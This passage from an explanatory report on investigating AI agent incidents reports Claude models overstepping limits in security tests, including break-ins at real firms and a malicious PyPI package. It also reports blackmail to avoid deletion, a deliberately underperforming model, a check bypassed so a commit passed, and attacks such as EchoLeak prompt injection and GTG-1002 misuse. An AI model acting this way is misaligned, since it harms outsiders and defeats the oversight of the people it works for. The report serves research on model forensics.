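
The second question, whether attackers exploited the weakness, matters most to Microsoft's customers. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that bad actors did not access sensitive user data. The American cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" under exploitation on 14 June, and SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes a weakness that attackers "could have" used. These accounts are consistent, but CISA's entry means only that no exploitation was known, and an attack could have gone unnoticed.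 The strength of Microsoft's denial depends on how thoroughly it searched for attacks. A convincing search would cover the whole period in which the weakness existed, including the time before the researchers reported it.

Willison (2025) writes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that a system is at risk when it has access to private data, reads hostile text and can send data out. An attacker may delete or disguise an email, but the theft still requires an outgoing request. An investigator could therefore look for requests to unfamiliar addresses soon after Copilot read a message from outside.

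Customers can do only part of this themselves. GCVE lists Copilot as an exclusively hosted service, meaning it runs only on Microsoft's systems. A customer may still have the suspicious email, but Microsoft would have to supply the old version of Copilot for a replay.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes misuse by people with accounts at the company. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and states with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. By its account, the operators used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and people intervened at perhaps four to six decisions in each campaign. The operators told Claude they worked for a cybersecurity firm and were running defensive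 tests, and they split the work into tasks that each looked harmless.

The operators misled the agent about the purpose of the work. The agent was not a confused deputy, because the operators already controlled the accounts and tools it used. An investigator who read a single transcript might see only what looked like an ordinary security test, so detecting the misuse requires connecting many sessions and comparing the claimed purpose with the actual targets.

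Security researchers questioned Anthropic's evidence. Kevin Beaumont criticised the lack of indicators of compromise, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that other defenders could have used to look for the same intruders. Dan Tentler doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented credentials. The company later corrected a claim that the attack had involved thousands of requests per second.

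These doubts affect some of Anthropic's claims more than others. Its logs would contain the operators' requests and Claude's actions, so it was well placed to detect the misuse. It also has a commercial interest in presenting its models as powerful. The 80 to 90% figure depends on what counts as a unit of work. The 2026 break-ins by agents at OpenAI and Anthropic, which Pustozerova and colleagues cite, make high autonomy easier to believe but are not evidence about this campaign.

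The claim of state sponsorship is the hardest for outsiders to assess, because it concerns the people behind the accounts and Anthropic published little of the evidence for it. An independent investigator with Anthropic's and the victims' logs could compare the times of Claude's tool calls with the times of the intrusions, and a close match would confirm that Claude had carried them out. Linking the operators to a government would require other evidence, such as payment records or servers the same group had used in earlier attacks.

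## Unexpected inputs and environments

An agent can also fail on an input that nobody tampered with, such as the genuine email that lists two accounts after a supplier's merger. To show that such an input was unexpected, the investigator needs a record from before the failure of what the designers assumed, perhaps in a design document, a prompt, a set of tests or a contract. Without one, the company could blame almost any failure on an unexpected input.

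If every email in the company's tests lists one account, that is good evidence that the designers assumed emails would list only one. If they wrote a rule for emails with two accounts, such as referring them to an accountant, and the agent doesn't follow it, the agent has a component bug.

| Form | Assumption that fails | In the payment pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed data | Inputs arrive complete and in the right format | A scan cuts off the last digits of an account number |
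| Missing resource | The tools and services the agent needs are available | The list of confirmed suppliers is offline |
| Impossible task | The agent can finish the task within its limits | The agent has to pay a supplier today, but the supplier's only account has closed |
| False statement about the environment | The designers' description of the environment is true | The system prompt describes the bank connection as a test copy, but it is live |
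| Fictional name that belongs to a real organisation | Invented names refer to nobody | Engineers test the pipeline with an invented supplier, and a real firm has that name |

One form can lead to another. A missing resource may make the task impossible, and an agent looking for another way to finish may then rely on a false description of its environment.

### Four break-ins during security tests

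Four incidents at Anthropic combined several of these forms. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations while taking security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) adds a fourth and examines why the models acted as they did.

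Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a route to the open internet. Anthropic also did not specify which systems belonged to the exercise. An outside company, Irregular, built all four tests, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. The models ran without the security safeguards of Anthropic's released products, which is standard in tests of this kind.

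| Model | Its situation | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable, and the command for giving up did not work | Broke into an outside organisation's machine, collected credentials, changed settings and read one person's details | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag, and a real company had almost the same name as the fictional target | Downloaded the real company's user records and altered some of them | The company's system stopped responding |
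| Claude Mythos 5 | A document in the exercise referred to PyPI, the real public registry for Python software | Published a malicious package on PyPI, which 15 outside systems installed | Its time ran out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Searched the internet for the target and broke into an unrelated company's system | It recognised a real company and stopped |

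In July, Anthropic rated the effects of the Opus 4.7 runs the most serious, because the model had reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's live data. Mythos 5's package was available for less than an hour. Anthropic believes the 15 systems that installed it all belonged to security companies checking new packages for malware. One of them leaked its credentials, and the model used these to get into that company's database.

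### The runs that the search missed

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet and found three incidents by the next day. When it published its findings, it had made contact with two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

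The search, which relied on AI agents, missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. It contained the Opus 4.6 incident from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. A first pass for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The scan found the same four incidents and, according to Anthropic, nothing else of similar or worse severity.

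The original figure of 141,006 covered only the runs that Anthropic had identified as relevant. An investigator who reports that a search found nothing more should also explain how the company chose which records to search.

A language model used to search transcripts may also be misled by another model's written reasoning. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, apparently because it treated as true the model's written claim that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The large scan may have had the same weakness, although it did find the Mythos 5 run again.

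### What the models believed

In July, Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had described the real internet as part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had said. By then, its researchers had paused the transcripts at many points to question the models, shown individual pieces of evidence to separate copies of the models, and replayed steps with the evidence altered.

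They assessed the early version of Opus 4.6 in less depth than the others. When they asked it what machines it was dealing with, it said 79% of the time that the machines were targets built for the exercise, and 21% of the time that they were real systems taking part in it. It never said that the machines most likely belonged to an unrelated third party, and it always claimed to have authorisation. However, in 1% of its blocks of written reasoning, all around one point in the run, it had considered that it might be attacking an unrelated third party. An investigator who saw only the later answers would have concluded that it had never considered this.

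Opus 4.7 identified its target more accurately, answering 89% of the time that the company was real, but it also answered 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the company's system. When researchers then asked who had granted that authority and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model answered every time that it did not have permission.

Mythos 5's stated belief is harder to accept. When researchers asked separate copies of the model whether each tool result from the run came from a real or a simulated system, the copies judged 79% of the results to be real. In the run itself, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet only three times, or for about 1% of its actions. Shortly after it decided to publish the package, it acknowledged in up to 88% of answers that its actions might affect real systems, but it almost never did so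 by the time it published.

The gap between 79% and 1% probably overstates the bias. The copies were answering a direct question, whereas the model in the run was only volunteering its views. The copies also saw each result without the earlier context, which included Anthropic's statement that there was no internet access, so some of the gap may reflect the model's reasonable reliance on that statement. Showing the copies the statement along with each result, but not the rest of the run, would help separate that reliance from bias.

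The research model is a closer comparison because it spent a long stretch of its run testing whether the internet it had found was real. It interpreted 31% of the evidence from that stretch as signs of a real system, while separate copies interpreted 66% of the same evidence that way. It concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It eventually stopped, but this may have been luck. When researchers replayed the run from that point, it backed down within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

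Anthropic also used interpretability tools, which are meant to describe what a model's internal activity represents. Mythos 5 called its environment simulated in 234 actions. For 44 of these, one tool's description included a signal that the environment was real. The tool's descriptions sometimes include made-up content, so Anthropic treats this as weak evidence.

All of these results come from the company that trained the models. METR agreed in September to investigate the four incidents independently, but it does not appear to have published its findings. Its later publications on Anthropic cover other subjects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses part of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. METR's November report on how AI speeds up Anthropic's research is also separate from its investigation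 of the break-ins, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

### Smaller cases outside security tests

On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which extended the search to other tests with internet access, to training and to its employees' use of Claude. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* lists four kinds of behaviour from that report: running commands on an outside server, submitting forms on real websites, getting around access restrictions on data, and evading the limits of a web-fetching tool.

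Some of these cases began with an ordinary obstacle. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude Mythos Preview received an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the university's server and used that flaw to finish the calculation on the server. An unreleased research model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form, but it expected another confirmation page and submitted the form several times.

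Haiku 4.5 also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working on example tasks with randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited actions such as logging in or sharing personal information, but did not mention submitting forms. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was making up sample content and not trying to deceive anyone. The police system marked the tip as spam, so investigators never received it. The department still objected to the delay between 18 July, when Haiku sent the tip, and 28 September, when Anthropic discovered it.

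According to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the break-ins and describes most of them as persistence, in which a model works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task as given. Even so, they weaken Anthropic's September judgment that the behaviour in the break-ins was unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to attack anything. The university task was a scientific calculation, and the model exploited a security flaw to complete it. Anthropic has since cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring work.

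### Should the designers have foreseen it?

Calling an input unexpected can excuse designers who should have expected it. After the July disclosure, Ross McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, argued that the outcome of such cases still depends on 30-year-old security fundamentals.

The details of the incidents largely support him. Testing every network route beforehand would have shown that the machines were not offline. The fictional company shared its name with an active website, which a quick search would probably have found. The research model's target was set to run for 24 hours, but runs in these incidents lasted up to about 34 hours of active work, so anyone who compared the two figures could have predicted that a model might lose its target partway through. In July, Anthropic listed internet access checks, live monitoring and closer transcript review among the measures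 that it and Irregular could have taken.

The strongest evidence is the January run. Three months before the April break-ins, a model in the same partner's environment reached the internet and attacked an outside organisation, but nobody noticed until August. Isolation was also faulty outside Irregular's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, reported other misconfigurations that models had used in the company's own test environments, although none had led to a compromise outside them.

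An input is unexpected if it contradicts what the designers assumed, whether or not they could reasonably have checked that assumption. If they could have, the missing check was an enabling condition. An investigator can therefore classify the internet connection as unexpected and still criticise both companies for not testing it.

Hindsight can make this criticism unfair, so the investigator should consider only checks that someone had reason to make at the time. Designers had reason to confirm that a machine running attack software was offline, even though few would have predicted that a security company's scanner would leak its credentials to a package it was examining.

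### What a surprise leaves unexplained

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the incidents to an environment that accidentally misled the models. This explains the situation the models were in, but not how they responded to it. If the reader agent finds two accounts in a supplier's email, it can choose one or ask an accountant, and the email does not determine which of these it does.

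Anthropic attributes the models' choices to *biased reasoning*, which means interpreting evidence selectively to justify the model's actions, and *recklessness*, which means continuing to pursue a task even when this could lead to harm. If a model's reasoning is biased, a false statement in the prompt is only part of the reason for its false belief. Correcting the belief may not change what a reckless model does.

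Mythos 5 showed signs of both. In one set of replays, researchers added evidence that the environment was real just before the model committed to publishing its package. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, roughly as often as before. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing by the original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish instead.

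Reminders of the exercise's limits also lost their effect quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent activity outweighs an instruction.

Opus 4.7 responded mainly to information about permission. In replays, it acted against the real company about 69% of the time, and adding a record that the company had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system prohibiting access reduced the rate to about 23%, and nearly all the remaining cases involved only reading. A prohibition from the operator stopped the behaviour completely. The shared name therefore explains much of the behaviour, because the model took it as a sign that the real company was part of the exercise. But the model almost never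 checked whether this was true, which Anthropic considers reckless.

The research model behaved as it did partly because it had no way to stop. Researchers replayed its run with instructions that it could end an impossible task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In every replay, it gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times.

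Models also differ in how they respond to the same unexpected situation. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. These rates are probably inflated, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and some models correctly believed they were in a simulation, but the exercise alone can hardly explain such a wide gap. In a later test with other tasks, Mythos 5 misused forbidden resources in 25.8% of scenarios, while several newer models did so in fewer than 2%, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026).

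Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it believes that leaving out early versions of some training tasks contributed. These tasks reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle, and Anthropic left them out partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now considers the omission a mistake. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, a version of the model trained on a broader set of these tasks scored about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released version.

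Anthropic believes that properly isolating the test environments would have prevented the four break-ins. However, isolation would not have corrected the models' tendencies, and Mythos 5 also attacked outsiders in a test where its internet access was intentional. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran that test in late July. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). In one of those runs, it mistook an unrelated software project for part of its target, tried to add malicious code to it, and used false identities to pressure the developer who had refused the code.

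Anthropic later replayed this run as well. According to Infobae, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, but in only 13% when researchers had first edited its notes to warn that real people could be harmed. Once the attack had begun, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% when researchers added explicit evidence that the developers were real. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI found the model often acknowledged the risk of harm when asked about it and continued anyway.

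## Knowing violation or mistake by the model

Claude Mythos 5's answers about the harm its attack could do show what it could work out when asked. The model may have been acting on something else a moment earlier, so the answers don't establish that it knew better.

*Model forensics* is the investigation of why a model took a concerning action. Its central distinction comes from Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on technical AGI safety. In a *mistake*, the system causes harm without realising it. In *misalignment*, it knows that the act goes against the user's intent and proceeds anyway, which makes the act a knowing violation. (The term has a wider use too. Dehghantanha and Homayoun apply it to research on whether an AI system caused an event at all and what triggered it.)

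If a coding agent deleted the code that monitors it only to make the program faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough to prevent a repeat. If the agent was trying to escape monitoring, it would probably look for a way around the filter.

The two definitions don't cover an agent that recognises an act as harmful but believes its principal wants it. If the payer agent sees that an account does not belong to the supplier but believes the payment is an authorised test, it has noticed the problem and is not defying the company. It is mistaken about what the company has permitted. When questioned by Anthropic about the company it had broken into, Claude Opus 4.7 gave roughly this kind of answer.

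### What a model can be said to know

An investigator can say that the payer agent knew the account was wrong without taking a view on whether it has experiences. The claim means that, during the run, the model represented the payment as one the company did not want, and that this could have affected what it did next. Researchers in model forensics similarly treat motives as simple factors that help explain a model's behaviour across many situations. Philosophers call this approach the intentional stance.

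Even so, "know" can mean several things, and a model may know something in one sense and not in another.

| What "know" might mean | Evidence for it | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The model had the information | The system prompt, or correct answers to later questions | It may not have used the information |
| The model stated it during the run | Written reasoning | The statement may have had no effect on the act |
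| The information affected what the model did | Changes in behaviour when the principal's wishes change, or attempts to hide the act | The change may have altered something else as well |
| The model's internal activity encoded it | Tools that read that activity | The tool may describe the activity wrongly |

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking shows that a model can have information without using it. Researchers gave the model some practice problems and asked it to write a prompt that would make an older model, GPT-3.5, better at mathematics in general. It often wrote the practice problems into the prompt, which raised the score without improving GPT-3.5's mathematics. When the software made it state after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this, it stopped. The researchers concluded that the original behaviour was poor judgement. That is plausible, but the repeated question was also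 a sign that somebody cared about the answer, so a model that had been doing this knowingly might have stopped too.

Comparing the model to a person can also mislead. A model could represent a payment as forbidden at one word of its output but not a few words later. One part of the network could produce the transfer while another part represents it as wrong. Whether the model knew the payment was forbidden may then have no single answer, and the investigator should report which representations appeared, when, and what they changed.

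### The argument for a knowing violation

To get from a harmful act to a knowing violation, an investigator has to establish three premises:

1. The model did something that its principal had not wanted.
2. When it acted, the model represented the act as against its principal's intent.
3. That representation was in play when the model chose the act. The model put some other end ahead of its principal's wishes, and no misreading explains the act equally well.

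The need for the last premise is easy to overlook. Suppose the payer agent writes early in a run that an account is not the supplier's. Compaction of the older text then drops the warning, and the agent pays. Someone searching the transcript would find both the warning and the payment, even though the agent no longer had the warning when it paid.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers studying deception and other kinds of misalignment often read too much into what models do. They blame unclear concepts, fragile datasets, poor experimental design and too few causal tests. Someone investigating a single incident faces the same problems, usually with less data.

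### What the principal wanted

A model can break an instruction because it conflicts with another instruction. The researchers Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda examined a test in which models solving mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when told not to. They found that the models were confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown, although the behaviour looked like self-preservation. The behaviour disappeared once the prompt said that the shutdown instruction took priority.

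The clarification directly addresses what the models thought their principal wanted. However, a firmer order might also restrain a model that had understood the weaker order and ignored it. The transcripts can help to distinguish misunderstanding from knowing disobedience, since a confused model might weigh the two instructions against each other before acting. In a similar case, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was explicitly instructed to use only one tool, but it disobeyed when that tool was corrupted. It stopped doing so when the instructions covered what to do if the tool failed.

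A model sometimes treats text as an instruction when nobody meant it as one. For example, DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a mathematics test after reading documentation that described what would happen to it if it scored too well. It often took the documentation as a request to underperform. Training may encourage this reading, because most of what a model encounters in a training task is there for a reason.

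Kroiz, Singh and colleagues warn in *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* that test environments can be contrived in many ways, and that many motives could lead to the same action. For example, if a task has no legitimate solution, the model's failure to choose one reveals little about its motives. Real incidents are less contrived, but real principals can be just as unclear, as the overnight courier and the 100-dollar limit showed.

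### What the model took the situation to be

A model may understand its instructions but misjudge the situation. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 received search results containing invented, defamatory material about the company, and it gave the user made-up results instead. Anthropic found that the model had mistaken the material for a prompt injection, which it had been trained to ignore, although its behavior looked like deception to protect its developer.

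Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated test environments as puzzles to solve by unconventional means, or as simulations where its actions had no consequences. The newer Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles, and instructions did little to stop it, but most of the cheating stopped when its opponent was human. This suggests that its behaviour depends on whether it expects to affect a person, which is reassuring only if it can tell when a person is involved.

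The belief that a situation is artificial can also be correct. When Anthropic reproduced its security incidents in simulations, the models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. A harmful act in such a test is weak evidence of a willingness to hurt real people. Some Gemini models worked out which misaligned action a test was designed to detect and deliberately took it. They recognised that the action was misaligned, but may have thought the testers wanted it.

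### What produced the act

In a widely discussed set of tests, models that learned they were about to be deleted blackmailed the person responsible. When Hopman and colleagues removed a prompt instruction telling the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%. Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the model's written reasoning had a negligible effect on how often it blackmailed someone.

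Hopman's results count against a strong drive for self-preservation, because most of the blackmail depended on a prompt that directed the model's attention to its own survival. They do not show that the blackmail was a mistake. A model that needs such a prompt before it blackmails someone may still represent blackmail as something its operator would forbid, and the model still blackmailed in 18% of runs without this particular prompt.

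Removing one factor at a time can also miss a cause, as it did with the two forged documents. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues had Kimi K2.5 improve an email asking investors for money. The company's documents included a legal review showing that its main client used the product for surveillance of an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model disclosed this to the investors in 65% of runs, but in none when the researchers replaced the surveillance material with something mundane.

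They then tested possible reasons for the disclosure. Removing the ethical content reduced the disclosure rate to 35%, while removing the legal risk or the risk to investors reduced it by only about ten percentage points. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference at first, but it reduced the rate from 18% to 13% after several other possible reasons had been removed. Only a combination of changes brought the rate down to about 3%.

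Investigators can also look for patterns across many situations. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, estimated how 12 features of the environment, six of them strategic, affected the rate of unsanctioned behaviour. They also guarded against circular analysis, which is using the same data to form and confirm a hypothesis. If an agent exceeds its authority more often when nobody is checking, that supports a strategic explanation better than any single transcript could. An investigator cannot draw on such patterns with only one incident and no faithful replay.

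Most of the cases above come from a list that researchers compiled to show that concerning behaviour can have benign causes, so they do not indicate how common such causes are. People also mistake knowing violations for confusion. In tests of OpenAI's o3, the model repeatedly worked out in its reasoning how it could get away with misbehaviour, and people still objected that it was only confused. Mistakes may become less common as models improve. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper that investigates models' motives in six environments, concludes that frontier models, unlike weaker ones, are strategic when they game a task's measure of success.

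### Kimi K2 Thinking and the type errors

The most detailed case in *Model Incrimination* is a small programming task. The researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking to improve type checking in a software library. (Type checking automatically tests whether each piece of code receives the kind of data it expects.) The model had to set up a check that would run before every commit, the step that saves a change to the project's history. It then had to add a marker file and commit it. The library already contained many type errors, so the new check blocked the commit.

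The model could either fix all the errors or break its instructions by using a workaround to get its commit through. It used a workaround in 13% of runs. In its reasoning, it often wrote that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, or argued that its own approach was more proper than the user's.

The researchers first asked whether the model was avoiding effort or had misunderstood the task. If it was avoiding effort, it should take fewer shortcuts when there were fewer errors to fix, and the rate of shortcuts did fall smoothly as they reduced the number of errors. If it had mistakenly believed that it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have given that advice when asked what another agent should do in the same situation, but it never did.

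Together these results make a simple misunderstanding unlikely. They are less useful for telling whether the model was lazy or found the task too difficult, because a model that doubted it could fix hundreds of errors would also take fewer shortcuts when only a few remained. The remarks about the amount of work favour the paper's conclusion that the model was lazy, meaning that it had a genuine disposition towards courses of action that take less effort.

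The researchers then tested whether Kimi knew that the developer would disapprove. They let it choose between a broad review of its work, which would reveal any workaround, and a narrow one, which would not. A model with something to hide should choose the narrow review more often after using a workaround than after fixing every error, but Kimi did not.

They concluded that the laziness was real and found no substantial evidence of misalignment, but they had limited confidence in the second finding. The model might have realised that it was in a test, or the choice of review might have confused it. It might also have been willing to take a shortcut but not to cover it up.

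That last possibility matters because a violation can be knowing without being concealed, as when an employee openly ignores a rule. Kimi argued that its approach was more proper than the user's, which suggests that it represented the two as different. That is part of what a knowing violation requires, but Kimi may still have expected the user to be satisfied with the result. A more direct test would be to ask Kimi, just before the workaround, what the user would think of it, and to see whether telling it explicitly that the user would object changes its choice.

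### Written reasoning as evidence

The Kimi investigation began with the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought). *Model Incrimination* describes this reasoning as "not always faithful" but a rich source of hypotheses, which the researchers test by changing the environment. The reasoning was useful in this case because it mentioned effort, which turned out to matter.

In the study of the funding email, the model's stated reasons were less reliable. Kimi K2.5 gave many reasons at once for warning investors, and ethics was not the most frequent, although removing the ethical content had the largest effect. The model's choice also depended on the recipient. It disclosed the surveillance in 88% of runs when writing to the board and in 11% when writing to landlords. The rates were only 29% for a reporter and 23% for a regulator, both of whom could have acted on ethical concerns. Singh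 and colleagues infer that the recipient's financial stake mattered as well as ethics.

Researchers can test whether particular sentences in the reasoning affect a model's behaviour by removing them and letting the model continue. *Why Did My Model Do That?* reports such a test in a case where DeepSeek R1 was deceptive about sabotaged tests, apparently to stay consistent with earlier behaviour that the researchers had invented and attributed to it. Removing sentences about its identity reduced the rate of deception from 46.9% to 33%, whereas the sentences about self-preservation in the blackmail tests had almost no effect. The investigator therefore cannot assume that a sentence influenced the model just because it sounds like a motive, or that none of the written reasoning did.

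If the payer agent writes "this is not the supplier's account, but I will pay anyway", the investigator has good evidence that the model represented the problem, even if the stated motive is wrong. If the agent writes nothing about the account, it may still have represented the problem. Explicit reasoning is therefore stronger evidence that the model knew than silence is that it did not. The explicit reasoning still needs checking, because the model may be acting out a scene it takes to be fictional.

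Some researchers hope that future models will remain *monitorable*, meaning that another system can predict important facts about their behaviour from their reasoning, even if people can no longer read it easily. That would help a company raise alarms, but it might not be enough for an investigation, because even if a monitor answered every yes-or-no question correctly, someone would still have to think of the right question. Few investigators would think to ask whether a model that invented search results believed it was resisting an attack.

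### Questioning the model afterwards

Asking the model why it acted is easy and sometimes informative. *Emergently Misaligned Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness* (2026) describes tests on versions of GPT-4.1 trained on wrong trivia answers or insecure code. Such narrow training can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations. The retrained models rated themselves as more harmful without seeing examples of their own bad behaviour, and as less harmful after further training reversed the damage. The harmfulness of their answers, the harmful intent they stated and their self-ratings had correlations between 0.79 and 0.90.

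The researchers could not establish whether the models were detecting something about themselves or had learned a harmful character along with that character's description of itself. Either way, the models' answers would help a developer screen for a general change in behaviour. They are less useful for explaining a particular payment, because a model can describe its character correctly and still be wrong about why it made that payment.

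Models can also learn to deny what they do. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess when asked directly. A model's denial therefore does not rule out the behaviour, but the study does not show how often ordinary models hide what they do, because the researchers deliberately trained these models to hide it.

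The wording of a question can also change the answer. In one environment in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Kimi K2 Thinking read a file containing a secret number. It said this was legitimate 80% of the time when researchers continued the run and asked, but never when they described the same act in the third person. The model may have recognised the violation and defended itself, or the run may have changed its view of what was allowed. An investigator who asked only one version of the question would have got a misleadingly clear answer.

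Investigators might eventually be able to use tools that read a model's internal activity instead of trusting what it says. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes checking whether an answer registers as a lie. An investigator could have the payer agent answer that the company would have approved the payment, and run the same check. This helps only if the detector is reliable, and one that works on known lies might fail on a model that has come to believe its own excuse.

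### When no concealment turns up

The first argument for counting a clean result in the model's favour is that a model that expects disapproval and wants to keep acting as it does has a reason to hide the evidence. If it has an easy opportunity to do so and does not take it, this is some reason to think it did not expect disapproval. The second is that if such results did not count, a company could never clear a model of an accusation of knowing violation.

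How much a clean result should count depends on how likely a guilty model was to fail the test. Let *p* be the probability of a knowing violation before the test, and *c* the chance that the test would reveal concealment if there was one. Assume that a model that made an honest mistake never appears to conceal anything. After a clean result, the probability is:

*p*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *pc*)

If *p* is 30% and the test would catch 80% of knowing violations, a clean result reduces the probability of a knowing violation to about 8%. If the test would catch only 10%, the probability is still about 28%. The dispute is therefore mostly about *c*, the share of knowing violations the test would catch, which investigators rarely know.

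There are several reasons to expect it to be low. A model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic tries to limit this problem in its audits by choosing main case studies in which the model does not mention being evaluated, but warns that this is far from enough to rule out subtler awareness. A capable model that meant to do harm would also tend to act where it had an innocent explanation, and would then have little to hide. A researcher writing on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubts that current assessment techniques alone could reliably catch a misaligned frontier model about a year from now.

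A test can still be valid when the model recognises that the environment is artificial. Singh and colleagues distinguish a model that notices this from one that also works out what the researchers are measuring, because only the second can adjust its behaviour to produce a particular result. In the funding email study, Kimi K2.5 behaved almost identically whether or not it mentioned that it might be in a test. However, this comparison includes only suspicions that the model stated.

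Researchers can estimate *c* with a positive control, a model known to have done the act knowingly. One proposal uses a task in which an agent repays 500 dollars to a friend. In one version, the agent has secret instructions to send the money to an address that differs from the friend's by one letter. In the other, the agent does the ordinary task, and researchers then edit the record so that the wrong address appears everywhere, as if the agent had received it from the start. Both records end in the same payment, but only the first agent knew that the money was going to the wrong person, so a sound method of investigation should incriminate that agent and clear the other.

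This control has a weakness, because an agent following secret instructions may behave differently from one that acquired a motive in training. But it would still show if the concealment test cannot catch even a simple case. If the company's investigators gave the payer agent a chance to hide its wrong payment and the agent did not take it, they should report that result along with how often the same test caught an agent they had instructed to steal.

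## Tests that separate the four explanations

When 48,000 euros go missing, the company usually cannot tell at first whether to suspect the model, an attacker, a bug or an email that nobody foresaw. It needs tests whose results would differ depending on which of these four explanations is right, and a test for concealment is relevant to only one of them.

### What each explanation predicts

The investigator replays the run in each of these tests, changing one thing in every test except the first. The entries describe what usually happens when only one explanation is correct.

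| Test | Component bug | Adversarial action | Unexpected input | Knowing violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay unchanged | Fails again, and ordinary inputs may fail too | Fails again while the hostile text or altered tool is present | Fails again while the unusual input is present | Fails again, at a rate that may vary with the situation |
| Remove suspect text | Little change | Failure stops if the attack was in the text | Failure stops if the text was the surprise | Little change |
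| Restore the previous version | Failure stops if an update introduced the bug | Little change, unless the attacker altered the new version | Little change | May change, because models differ in their tendencies |
| Repair the environment | Little change | Little change | Failure stops if the environment was the surprise | Failure stops here but may return at another obstacle |
| Clarify the instruction | Little change | Little change, or fewer failures | Failure often stops | Failure continues, or the agent tries another route |
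| Vary the chance of detection | No change | No change | No change | More failures when detection seems unlikely |

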